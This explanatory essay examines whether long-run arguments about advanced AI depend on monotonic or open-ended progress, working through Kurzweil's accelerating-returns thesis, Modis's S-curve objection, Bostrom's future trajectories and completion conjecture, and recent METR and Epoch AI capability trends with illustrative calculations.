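# Do long-run arguments about advanced AI require open-ended, monotonic progress?

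## What monotonic, open-ended and cyclical progress mean

A long-run trajectory argument is an argument about the path civilization will take over centuries or longer. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) places the subject in a long tradition that includes religious teachings about the end of the world and the philosophies of Kant, Hegel and Marx. Many recent arguments focus on artificial intelligence. Their proponents hold that machines able to match or surpass the human intellect will take civilization far beyond its present condition, for better or worse.

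In such arguments, advanced AI continues a trend, marks a threshold beyond which human affairs change in kind, or starts a feedback loop. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, reasoning that a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can build a better one. Advanced AI can also result from competition, if firms or states that adopt more capable systems displace those that do not.

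Each of these arguments relies on some notion of progress, but the word is ambiguous in two ways. Progress can follow several quite different curves, and it can be progress in a civilization's abilities, its production or the quality of life in it.

### The shapes

Suppose we measure a quantity once a century. Progress in that quantity is *monotonic* if the figure never falls between measurements. It is *open-ended* if it has no upper bound and no final state, so that the figure eventually passes any given number. *Upward drift* is a tendency to rise on average, even if the figure sometimes falls. A *threshold crossing* occurs when the quantity reaches a given level once, whatever happened before. A *plateau* is a lasting halt in growth, at any level. A *cycle* is a repeated rise and fall that brings the quantity back to roughly where it started.

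Progress can have one of these properties without another, as four invented series show. In series A, each step closes half of the remaining gap to 100. Series B repeatedly rises by 20 and then falls by 10. Series C swings between two values forever. Series D swings in the same way at first, then settles at a higher level.

| Series | Ever falls? | Upper bound? | Reaches 60? | Reaches 120? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
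| A: 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 … | No | Yes, 100 | Yes | No |
| B: 10, 30, 20, 40, 30, 50, 40, 60 … | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C: 20, 40, 20, 40, 20, 40 … | Yes | Yes, 40 | No | No |
| D: 20, 40, 20, 40, 20, 70, 90, 90 … | Yes | Yes, 90 | Yes | No |

Series A is monotonic but never reaches 120. Series B falls at every second step, yet it reaches 120 at its twentieth entry and eventually passes every other number. So neither monotonic nor open-ended progress implies the other. An argument that requires civilization to reach 60 works with A, B or D, but one that requires 120 works only with B. For the second argument, the height of the ceiling matters much more than the absence of setbacks.

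Series B makes upward drift look safer than it is, because its falls are always 10. A civilization whose setbacks vary in size may suffer one from which it never recovers, even if its average has been rising for centuries.

Series C and D are identical for their first five entries, so an observer at the fifth cannot tell which one he is in. Bostrom makes the same point about cyclical views of history. A cycle can contain long periods of steady, cumulative development, each followed by a decay that undoes it, so progress within a period is compatible with history having no overall direction. For most of history, technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice and people generally expected material conditions to stay the same, so it was not unusual to believe that history had no overall direction.

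Whether a record looks monotonic also depends on how often one measures and over what area. Taking every second entry of series B, starting with the first, gives 10, 20, 30, 40, which rises without a break. A region can lose skills that survive elsewhere, so the world's best technology can keep improving while some places regress. Bostrom grants that some regions have stagnated or regressed for long periods but still finds the overall pattern of technological accumulation "unmistakable". In the terms used here, he is claiming upward drift, which allows for some declines and leaves open whether the rise has a ceiling.

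### Capability, output and welfare

*Capability* is what a civilization or system can do, whether or not doing it is good. *Output* is what it produces. *Welfare* is how good life is in it. Population is a measure of scale, so it is closer to output than to welfare.

Capability and output differ because people can leave an ability unused. A country that knows how to build reactors, for example, may choose to build none. The word "progress" tends to hide that both also differ from welfare, so Bostrom prefers "technological development". He observes that "progress" implies things are getting better, but more technological capability does not by definition make anything better. Even if capability and welfare have usually risen together in the past, nobody should simply assume that they will continue to do so.

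Welfare can also be negative, unlike population or the amount of money people spend on goods and services, as Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. They count an experience as negative when, other things equal, the person would rather be unconscious than have it. If the total across a population were negative, total misery could increase as the civilization grew, and its welfare curve would be the usual rising curve turned upside down.

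Measuring welfare also requires deciding whose welfare counts and how to add it up. Some ethical theories use the total, others the average or the welfare of the worst-off. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and they consider it plausible that the suffering of farm animals already makes the world's aggregate value negative. On that view, two centuries of industrial growth might be a decline. Even someone who rejects that view has to choose a measure before saying whether welfare has risen, which is mostly unnecessary for saying whether we can do more than our ancestors.

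The first farmers are the standard historical case in which the quantities diverged. Over the last 12,000 years, most human populations switched from foraging to some form of agriculture. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020), the total supply of food energy rose, and population grew too, mainly because women had children at shorter intervals. But diets became less varied, the risk of famine rose, and settled life brought new infections. An earlier, classic review by Cohen and Armelagos found many archaeological signs that health worsened in the early agricultural era, and this became the dominant view.

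Wells and Stock propose a reason why population and ill health rose together. A body has a finite amount of energy to divide between growth, maintenance, reproduction and defence against disease. If farming brought both more food and more infection, it would have favoured putting more energy into defence and reproduction. That would have left less for growth and maintenance, producing more people in poorer condition. This is a hypothesis, but if it is correct, farming caused both trends.

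Skeletal evidence from the central Mediterranean only partly fits the simple account in which farming made populations larger and people shorter. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) estimates the height of 361 people who lived there over the past 30,000 years, and uses 5,263 radiocarbon dates as a stand-in for population size. Population began to climb when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked about 7,500 years ago. Average height reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago and then gradually recovered. But people in the region had been getting shorter since long before farming, and the steeper part of the decline began around 9,000 years ago, some nine centuries too early for farming to have started it. Population also shrank after its peak, until roughly the time when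 height reached its lowest point. So population rose while height fell for only about the first six centuries of farming in the region.

In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) found that skeletal growth in Central and Southeast Europe was stunted after the shift to farming and took some 6,000 years to recover. They too caution that the pattern varies by region.

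Height is a proxy that reflects childhood nutrition and disease, which are only part of welfare. The review *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* adds that weaker bones among farmers need not have meant more fractures, if the bones were still strong enough for the loads on them. It also notes that children in farming societies generally start work earlier than the children of hunter-gatherers, a disadvantage that height measurements could easily miss. The case supports the fairly modest conclusion that capability and output can rise while an important part of welfare falls, and that the fall can last for many generations before it reverses.

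A much more extreme divergence is conceivable. Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* sets aside sudden catastrophe and considers a future in which evolution continues towards ever greater complexity, and so makes uninterrupted progress by that measure, while everything people value disappears.

### Two ways of sorting the possible futures

Bostrom divides humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He draws them as curves of technological development over time and warns that a higher point on the chart is not necessarily better.

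Extinction here means that humanity dies out without successors within perhaps 100,000 years. The curve may have any shape before it stops. Extinction is the only family whose final state is certain to be permanent.

In recurrent collapse, civilization falls and recovers indefinitely within a narrow band, like series C. This family of scenarios requires civilization as a whole to fail repeatedly, which has not yet happened, since all past collapses were local. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization but too weak to kill off the species. Bostrom expects the pattern to break eventually.

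Bostrom's plateau family contains two curves, one that stays near today's level and one that climbs a good deal further before it levels off. Both stop short of a radical change in the human condition, so his use of "plateau" is narrower than the definition given earlier. A civilization that rose enormously and then stopped advancing permanently would be on a plateau in the ordinary sense, but he would classify it as posthumanity.

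A civilization belongs to the last family, posthumanity, if it meets any one of several conditions, among them a population above one trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or psychological suffering that has become rare. It does not have to alter human biology. Because one condition is enough, a civilization of more than a trillion people would qualify even if they were all miserable. The rise may be slow, or abrupt enough that writers call it a "singularity", and it may follow any number of collapses. Afterwards the civilization may level off, keep growing or slide back to a human condition, although Bostrom thinks the yearly chance of a slide might shrink with time. Posthumanity is defined by crossing a threshold, so Series A, B and D would all qualify if the threshold were 60, and the label alone does not distinguish them.

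Baum and colleagues also use four types, but they define them differently and let them overlap. They leave the vertical axis of their charts unlabelled because there are several reasonable ways to measure a civilization's size.

Baum and colleagues' *status quo* trajectories continue the present civilization in something like its current form. This could mean that the present state persists or that present rates of change do, but under the second reading, an ordinary growth rate that compounds for a few thousand years produces a world nobody would recognize. Baum and colleagues restrict the type to futures without radical change in either the state of civilization or its rates of change, which permits gentle growth, gentle decline and small fluctuations. They think a status quo trajectory is unlikely to last.

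*Catastrophe* trajectories include any path with a serious fall, whether it ends in total loss or higher than it began. They cover what Bostrom splits between extinction and recurrent collapse, along with many paths that fit neither. Survivors might keep agriculture and lose industry, or lose both. They might then stay at that level, die out later, rebuild and collapse again, or rebuild and surpass the civilization that fell. Baum and colleagues also allow for cycles whose peaks rise or fall over time, and tentatively expect successive civilizations to be smaller because earlier ones would have burned the accessible fossil fuels.

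Baum and colleagues describe *technological transformation* trajectories, in which radical breakthroughs put civilization on a fundamentally different course, and *astronomical* trajectories, in which civilization spreads beyond Earth. Advanced AI is one of their three main examples of such breakthroughs, along with biotechnology and nanotechnology. They sketch the same set of curves for both kinds of trajectory. Each begins with exponential growth, which then continues without end, is limited by a fixed maximum size, stops at a fixed date, or ends in a crash at a fixed date. Growth might also taper off gradually or give way to oscillation. Only the first of these curves is open-ended, and Baum and colleagues judge that even a civilization that colonizes space will most likely come to an end.

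They use a small calculation to show why the choice among these curves matters in practice. One civilization has size 2^*t* at time *t*, so it doubles with each unit of time. A second begins the same growth *n* units later, so its size is 2^(*t* − *n*). If size has a fixed maximum, the latecomer eventually reaches the same level, and the delay makes no difference in the long run. On the other three curves, the latecomer stays smaller for as long as both exist. A delay of ten doublings would leave it at about a thousandth of the first civilization's size.

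## Arguments that extend an accelerating trend

Some writers believe that technology has long improved exponentially. They measure how fast it has improved, find that the pace keeps rising, and infer that this will continue until human affairs change beyond recognition. This argument depends more on steady progress than most other arguments for a transformed future do.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea of an accelerating trend to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. Adams later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, published the first claim that a technological singularity was inevitable. Ten years later he named three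 causes, of which only the first extends a trend: constant acceleration, an explosion of machine intelligence, and people's desire to get ahead of their competitors.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the argument furthest. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) begins with a feedback loop in which people use the best tools of one generation to build the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers, so improvements come faster each time. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money, which speeds up its development further.

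Kurzweil grants that no single technology can improve exponentially forever. Each follows an *S-curve*, in which growth starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. When one method nears its ceiling, people switch to another with more room to improve, which starts its own S-curve. According to Kurzweil's law, overall progress across these successive S-curves is exponential.

His main example is computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. Five technologies succeeded one another: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. *Moore's law*, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of them. Speed per dollar kept rising through all four transitions, and its growth accelerated. It doubled every three years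 between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, expresses the feedback loop in equations. Kurzweil assumes that computing power per dollar, *V*, is proportional to knowledge about building computers, *W*, so *V* = *c*₁*W*. He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to this power, so d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. Combining the two gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which means knowledge grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this "double exponential" growth and thinks it fits the data.

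The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which means that doubling computing power always doubles the speed at which people learn, however much they have already discovered. This assumption fails if discoveries get harder to make, as some economists believe they do. Double exponential growth also requires spending to keep rising, and no industry can outgrow the economy for long. An industry that started at 1% of the economy and doubled its share every five years would take up the whole economy in about 33 years.

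Kurzweil concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. If the pace doubles every decade, about half of that progress comes in the 2090s, so the figure depends on the trend lasting to the end of the century. He does not expect the trend to last forever, because matter and energy can support only so much intelligence, and he expects that limit to become an issue within a couple of centuries. So he does not quite claim that progress is open-ended, only that the ceiling is too far away to matter for now.

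Kurzweil also argues that history's disasters have barely disturbed the trend. In a 2007 talk, he marvelled at how smooth the curves are, given that they combine the activity of millions of people through wars and recessions. He compared this to a gas, in which each molecule moves unpredictably but the gas as a whole follows precise laws. The 2005 appendix treats recessions, including the Great Depression, as a fairly weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. In *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), the investor Steve Jurvetson goes further, claiming that the Depression and both world wars had "no meaningful impact" on the path of innovation.

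These claims mix capability with output. The appendix says only that output recovers after falling in a depression. The computing curve measures something closer to capability, which is much harder to lose, because engineers still know how to build computers when a slump reduces sales.

The comparison with a gas is also weaker than it looks. A gas is predictable because the random motions of its molecules largely cancel out. The failures of separate companies may cancel out in the same way, but a disaster that hits every company at once would not. The world wars left American laboratories intact, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a catastrophe that hits every country.

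### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

The table compares a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every period with an S-curve that starts at the same level and grows almost as fast at first, but has a ceiling of 100. The curve is the standard S-curve, the *logistic*, which grows at a rate proportional to both its current level and the distance left to its ceiling. Its value after *t* periods is 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−*t*)). The last column shows the same curve with a ceiling of 10,000.

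| Periods | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 929 |

After three periods the exponential has reached 8 and the lower S-curve about 7.5, a difference that a 10% measurement error would hide. After seven periods they have reached 128 and about 56, and the difference is clear. But an observer who has ruled out a ceiling of 100 by then still cannot rule out one of 10,000. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold delays the slowdown by fewer than seven periods, so early data are very weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

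Forecasters have studied how much data they need to locate the ceiling. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb applies when the data cover at least half of the curve's range. In the example with a ceiling of 100, the data reach that point shortly before the seventh period, when the slowdown is already obvious.

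Kurzweil replies that it doesn't matter if each S-curve flattens, as long as another follows. But a chain of S-curves is exponential only if new ones arrive at a steady rate. Suppose each new technology improves performance tenfold and then stalls. Performance grows exponentially if each technology takes ten years to run its course and give way to the next, but not if the first takes ten years, the second 20, the third 40, and so on.

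| Years | A new technology every 10 years | Each takes twice as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 70 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| 150 | 1,000 trillion | 10,000 |

Each technology in the second world is as good as its counterpart in the first, and progress never reverses or ends, but growth is no longer exponential. Exponential growth also depends on the size of the steps. If each technology added a fixed amount instead of multiplying what came before, the total would rise only linearly, even if successors kept arriving on schedule forever.

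To explain why large enough successors to each computing method would keep arriving on time, Kurzweil points to ever better tools, human ingenuity in changing markets, and the profits that await whoever builds a more capable machine. He also lists candidates for the next stage of computing, including nanotubes, optical computing and quantum computing. These are good reasons to expect people to search hard, but they do not guarantee that a better method exists or that anyone will find it before the old one stalls. Kurzweil also quotes a rival explanation of Moore's law from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called it a set of industry expectations and goals. If Isaac was right, the trend lasted because companies planned around it, and it could stop when they could no longer afford to keep it going.

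The historical evidence that successor technologies arrive on time consists of four transitions in computing and similar curves for a range of other technologies. The online *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked his examples, since he does not mention the many technologies that have violated his law. This is a serious problem for a law that is supposed to cover all of technology, but less so for a forecast about computing alone.

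### Modis's objection

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that successive S-curves fit inside a larger one, which eventually saturates too. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves.

Modis calculates that the small S-curves get longer until the middle of the large one and then get shorter. He infers that a technology is about 87% exhausted if new products replace old ones three times as often as they used to. Kurzweil would see the same quickening as acceleration. We can't determine who is right from the frequency of new products alone, because we also need to know how much each one adds.

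Modis then tries to estimate how much growth remains. By the time an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is already 15% above it, a gap he thinks most people would find significant. At that point the ceiling is only about seven times the current level. He adds that a growth process cannot seriously affect society until it reaches about 10% of its final size, just as a rabbit can still eat a seedling that is less than a tenth of the tree's height. He concludes that any trend already transforming society has roughly a tenfold increase left. He checks this against American oil production, transistor counts and world population, and puts each ceiling at no more than 14 times the level at which the trend began to matter.

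The 10% rule is the weak point, because the ceilings in his examples come from fitted curves and he has to judge when each trend began to matter. His transistor data even suggest a counterexample. He reports that the number of transistors on Intel's chips doubled about every two years for four decades. Computers were probably already having serious effects on society by 1990, and the count rose about two-thousandfold from then to 2012.

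Fisher and Severini report Kurzweil's reply that he and Modis simply disagree about how long the S-curves will take to level off. Modis similarly says that Kurzweil's book accepts that the exponentials will eventually become S-curves, but only after the singularity. Both therefore expect growth to level off, but they disagree about how high it will get first, which early data cannot settle.

Modis's own record shows how hard it is to find a ceiling. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and concluded that it would level off at about 72% of the American population. Fisher and Severini put the share at around 92% and still rising. A percentage has a built-in maximum, so this should have been a favourable case for the method.

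Modis could answer that another S-curve has begun, since he expected a second phase of internet growth after a lull of about ten years. But Kurzweil also appeals to new S-curves. If another one can always be assumed, renewed growth can never refute Modis and a stall can never refute Kurzweil. To be testable, either theory needs to predict when the next S-curve will start and how high it will go.

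They also disagree about a much longer trend. An early chart in Kurzweil's book uses Modis's data on turning points from the Big Bang to the internet, which get closer together towards the present. Modis took 302 milestones from 15 lists, grouped them into 28 clusters, and fitted an exponential and an S-curve. The exponential predicted the next milestones in 2009 and 2015, and one every six days by 2022, while the S-curve predicted the next one in 2033. Writing in 2012, Modis saw no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone. But he also concedes that the acceleration may be an illusion, because people remember recent events better and find them more important. That would make the series poor evidence for either curve.

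### What believers have to assume

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, think that such disputes have more to do with views of history than with technical facts. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and divide each camp by how confident its members are in long-range prediction.

Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable. Fisher and Severini include Vinge, Kurzweil and the executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI in this group. Weak transformationalists such as Bostrom think it is likely. Weak skeptics such as Modis are willing to forecast the distant future but reject the exponential model. Strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, estimated the effects of AI no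 more than ten years ahead.

Fisher and Severini then describe three possible worlds, according to whether innovations keep up with *bottlenecks*, the obstacles that hold back further progress. In the "stagnation" world, bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, and each advance is harder to make than the last. In the "steady-state" world, the two stay in balance. In the "singularity" world, innovations grow faster than bottlenecks, and each makes the next one easier. Fisher and Severini do not expect the world to stay in any one of these states permanently, and they allow for cycles.

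The scheme is useful for asking whether progress is getting easier or harder, but it is less informative about the shape of the curve. Fisher and Severini assume that innovations add to technology in proportion to its existing level, so a steady state might itself mean growth by a constant percentage, which is exponential. They also assume that new bottlenecks never subtract from existing technology. In their model, progress can slow almost to a stop but cannot reverse, so it is monotonic even in the most pessimistic world. Only events outside the model, such as wars, can cause losses of capability.

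Their most important claim is that people who believe *artificial general intelligence* (AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks) is on the horizon must argue for three things to justify that belief. Such intelligence must be possible and recognizable, the historical process must stay much the same over the long term, and technology must continue to progress exponentially. Strong transformationalists must be certain of all three.

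This fairly describes what Kurzweil needs. His timetable puts the singularity in the mid-2040s, and a modest slowdown would make that date too early. But the third requirement is too strong for many other believers. If general intelligence requires a level of 50, the exponential gets there after about 5.6 periods and the S-curve with a ceiling of 100 after about 6.6. The S-curve eventually levels off, but it reaches the required level only one period later. Even a straight line that rises by 1 per period gets there after 49 periods. These believers need only a ceiling above the required level and enough growth to reach that level in the time available.

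The second requirement does not apply to every argument either. Someone who thinks that AI will start a new feedback loop is predicting that the historical process will change. Bostrom's definition of posthumanity also allows civilization to collapse any number of times before it becomes posthuman, although Fisher and Severini say that his posthumanity depends on current trends continuing indefinitely.

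Fisher and Severini suspect that weaker arguments rely on an unstated assumption of exponential growth. Their example is Bostrom's use of surveys in which AI experts estimated when machines would reach human level. Only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran. These figures are a good reason to distrust the dates, but they do not show that the conclusion needs exponential growth, because people can reach a belief through a bad argument when a more modest one would have been enough.

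### Current trends in AI

Today's trend arguments use measurements of AI systems instead of milestones in the history of the universe. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

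The measured speed of this trend depends on the start date. In METR's January table, the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, every 131 days from 2023, and about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) finds a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time. Over five years, the horizon would grow about 1.5 million-fold if it doubled every 89 days, but only about 600-fold if it doubled every 196 days.

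METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so it cannot accurately measure the best models. Without longer tasks, it cannot tell whether the trend is continuing, speeding up or slowing down. This is a bigger problem than the correction described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026), which lowered recent values by up to 20% but barely affects a trend in which values double several times a year.

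Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark scores into its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In a later data insight (September 2026), Epoch AI reports a slope of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore sped up once and has since risen in roughly a straight line. This does not contradict METR's exponential, because the two scales differ. The index has no natural zero, so its scores have no meaningful doubling time.

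These data are good evidence about the near future. On a single S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start, whereas METR's doubling time has shortened. So the measured range shows no sign of a ceiling, and AI systems will probably soon perform slightly better than today's best. Kurzweil might say that a new method has replaced an old one, though the speed-up alone is not enough to establish its cause.

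A few years of such data cannot support a forecast for centuries. If the time horizon doubled every four months for another decade, it would pass two million years of round-the-clock human work, and the measure would become meaningless long before then. The data also cover only what AI systems can do on selected tests. They do not measure what a civilization produces or how well people live, and they are weak evidence about whether societies will keep paying for the research.

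A short record also gives little evidence about rare setbacks. Suppose a disaster capable of ending the trend has a 1% chance of occurring each year. The chance of seeing no such disaster in the seven years since 2019 would be about 93%, so we should expect a smooth curve over that period even if the danger is real. Over a century, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 63%.

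## Arguments that need a threshold to be crossed only once

An argument that civilization will eventually reach a certain level can allow any number of collapses along the way, as long as somebody survives to try again. A disaster that set computing back by a century would ruin Kurzweil's timetable, but it would do far less damage to an argument of this kind. Bostrom makes two such arguments in *The Future of Humanity*. The first is that continued research will eventually yield every important capability, and the second is that civilization cannot keep collapsing and recovering forever.

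### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* is that if people never effectively stop trying to develop science and technology, they will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide. A technology counts as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, even if nobody yet knows how to build it. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on a website for the effective altruism movement, omits the words "important" and "basic", which makes the claim stronger. Bostrom's version could be true even if nobody ever invented some trivial gadget.

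He compares the capabilities to a large but finite box, and research effort to sand poured into it. The way people pour the sand determines where it piles up first, but if they keep pouring, they eventually fill the whole box. Similarly, funding one field instead of another changes the order in which capabilities arrive. A neglected capability may still arrive by an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route easy enough to take only a tiny effort.

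Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might depend on a technology that is physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop, even with unlimited time. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though they continue other research. A permanent worldwide ban on one line of research could have this effect, if no other technology provided the same capability.

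Someone can also accept the conjecture but expect its condition to fail because research will effectively cease before it is complete. Extinction would end research, and a decision to stop might too. Bostrom thinks a deliberate halt would be hard to achieve. Enough people would have to want one despite the present momentum of research, enforce it everywhere, including against underground movements, and maintain it for tens of thousands of years. If they managed this with mind control or global surveillance, those methods might change the human condition so much that the result would count as posthuman.

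The order in which capabilities arrive can affect whether research continues. A civilization that learns to make a deadly virus before it learns to make the vaccine may not survive to develop the remaining capabilities. So even if the conjecture is true, short-term choices about research can matter a great deal.

The conjecture is also stronger than most threshold arguments require. A single unreachable capability would refute it, but would not keep civilization below the posthuman threshold if another route were open. Bostrom uses this point against the idea that technology will level off because further progress is too difficult. If the difficulty is only that there are many feasible steps, progress takes longer but does not stop. A real barrier would require something like an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and can't be built by trial and error or tested in parts. Such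 barriers would also have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, and Bostrom thinks this is unlikely.

The comparison with sand has a weakness, because it assumes the sand stays in the box. Suppose people pour in 10 units each century, and a collapse then removes a fifth of everything there. The amount left after each collapse rises towards 40 units but never exceeds it, so a box that holds 100 units never fills. If each collapse removed a fixed 5 units instead, the box would fill in 19 centuries. Research can therefore overcome losses of a limited size, but perhaps not losses that grow with what people have learned. Under the second kind of loss, capabilities that depend on much accumulated knowledge could stay out of reach forever.

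The conjecture requires knowledge to accumulate faster than people lose it, but progress need not be monotonic. It need not be open-ended either, because a finite set of possible discoveries can be completed.

### Why an endless cycle is hard to sustain

In his second argument, Bostrom points out that most explanations of why one civilization collapses do not explain why every later one would too. If the cause affects only some advanced civilizations, or if they have a realistic chance of counteracting it, one will eventually avoid collapse. The cause must also leave survivors every time, so he concludes that endless recurrent collapse requires a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism" that brings civilization down whenever it rises too far and lets it recover whenever it falls.

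He does not prove that no such mechanism exists. One could be that any civilization advanced enough to become posthuman must first acquire weapons that can destroy it, and always uses them. For the cycle to continue forever, every civilization would have to use these weapons, and some people would have to survive every war. Even a small chance each time that the civilization keeps the peace, or that the war leaves no survivors, would eventually end the cycle.

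### The probability of a breakout

Suppose for now that extinction is impossible, so the cycle can end only if civilization crosses the threshold. Call this a breakout, and let *p*ᵢ be the chance that it happens in cycle *i*, given that it has not happened before. The chance that civilization is still in the cycle after *n* rounds is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

If every *p*ᵢ is below 1, this product shrinks to zero exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … grows without limit. Since 1 − *p* is at most e^(−*p*), the product is at most e^(−(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)), which goes to zero as the sum grows without limit. If the sum stays finite, the product approaches a number above zero, which is the chance that civilization never breaks out.

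The table shows the chance of no breakout in three cases. In the first, the chance of a breakout is 1% in every cycle. In the second, it is 1/(*i* + 1) in cycle *i*, so it falls from 50% to 33%, 25% and so on. In the third, it is 1/(*i* + 1)², so it falls from 25% to 11%, 6% and so on.

| Cycles completed | 1% every time | 1/(*i* + 1) | 1/(*i* + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 91% | 10% | 55% |
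| 99 | 37% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

With a constant 1% chance per cycle, half of all histories have broken out by the 69th cycle, and nearly all do so eventually. In the second case, the product simplifies to 1/(*n* + 1), which also goes to zero, so a breakout is certain even though its chance per cycle keeps falling. In the third, the product simplifies to (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* + 1)), which approaches one half, so half of all histories never break out even though the chance is above zero in every cycle.

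Bostrom allows for the third case, saying that the pattern will break with probability one unless the chance of a breakout converges to zero quickly enough. Whether a break is certain therefore depends on how quickly that chance fades, not on how large it is at first.

The second case also describes what an ignorant observer should believe. Suppose the true chance is the same in every cycle, but he considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. Before the first cycle he should put the chance of a breakout at 1/2. After one failure he should lower it to 1/3, after two to 1/4, and so on.

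That observer gives no special weight to the possibility that a breakout is impossible, but someone who takes the thermostat seriously should. If she is 20% confident that the chance of a breakout is exactly zero and 80% confident that it is 1% per cycle, her probability of an eventual breakout cannot exceed 80%, however many cycles there are. If civilization then failed to break out 300 times in a row, her confidence in the thermostat should rise to about 84%. We can calculate what follows from a lasting chance of a breakout, but the calculation cannot establish that such a chance exists.

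### Extinction as a rival exit

Extinction also ends the cycle. Suppose that in each cycle civilization has a 1% chance of breaking out and a 3% chance of dying out. The cycle is then certain to end, and half of all histories have left it by the 17th round. But only a quarter of them leave by breaking out, because the chance is

1% / (1% + 3%) = 25%.

The ratio between the two risks determines the result. If both were cut to a tenth, the cycles would continue for about ten times as long, but still only a quarter of histories would break out. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% per cycle and the chance of a breakout stayed at 1%, about 91% of histories would break out.

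Bostrom mentions another way recurrent collapse could end: a stable and sustainable global civilization that never becomes posthuman. Each such alternative reduces the share of histories that cross the threshold. His argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that recurrent collapse lasts forever, but much less reason to be optimistic about what replaces it.

The probability that civilization has crossed the threshold at least once does rise monotonically. With a 1% chance of breaking out and a 3% chance of extinction in each cycle, that probability is 1% after one cycle, about 8% after ten and nearly 25% after a hundred. It can never fall, because later events can't undo a crossing. But the same is true of the cumulative probability of any event that might happen, including extinction. The rise doesn't show that civilization is more advanced in the hundredth cycle than in the first, since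 its level could swing between the same two values the whole time.

### Whether later attempts are harder

The argument so far depends on how a collapse changes the chance of a later breakout. Used-up resources and lost knowledge would lower it, while ruins and books could raise it.

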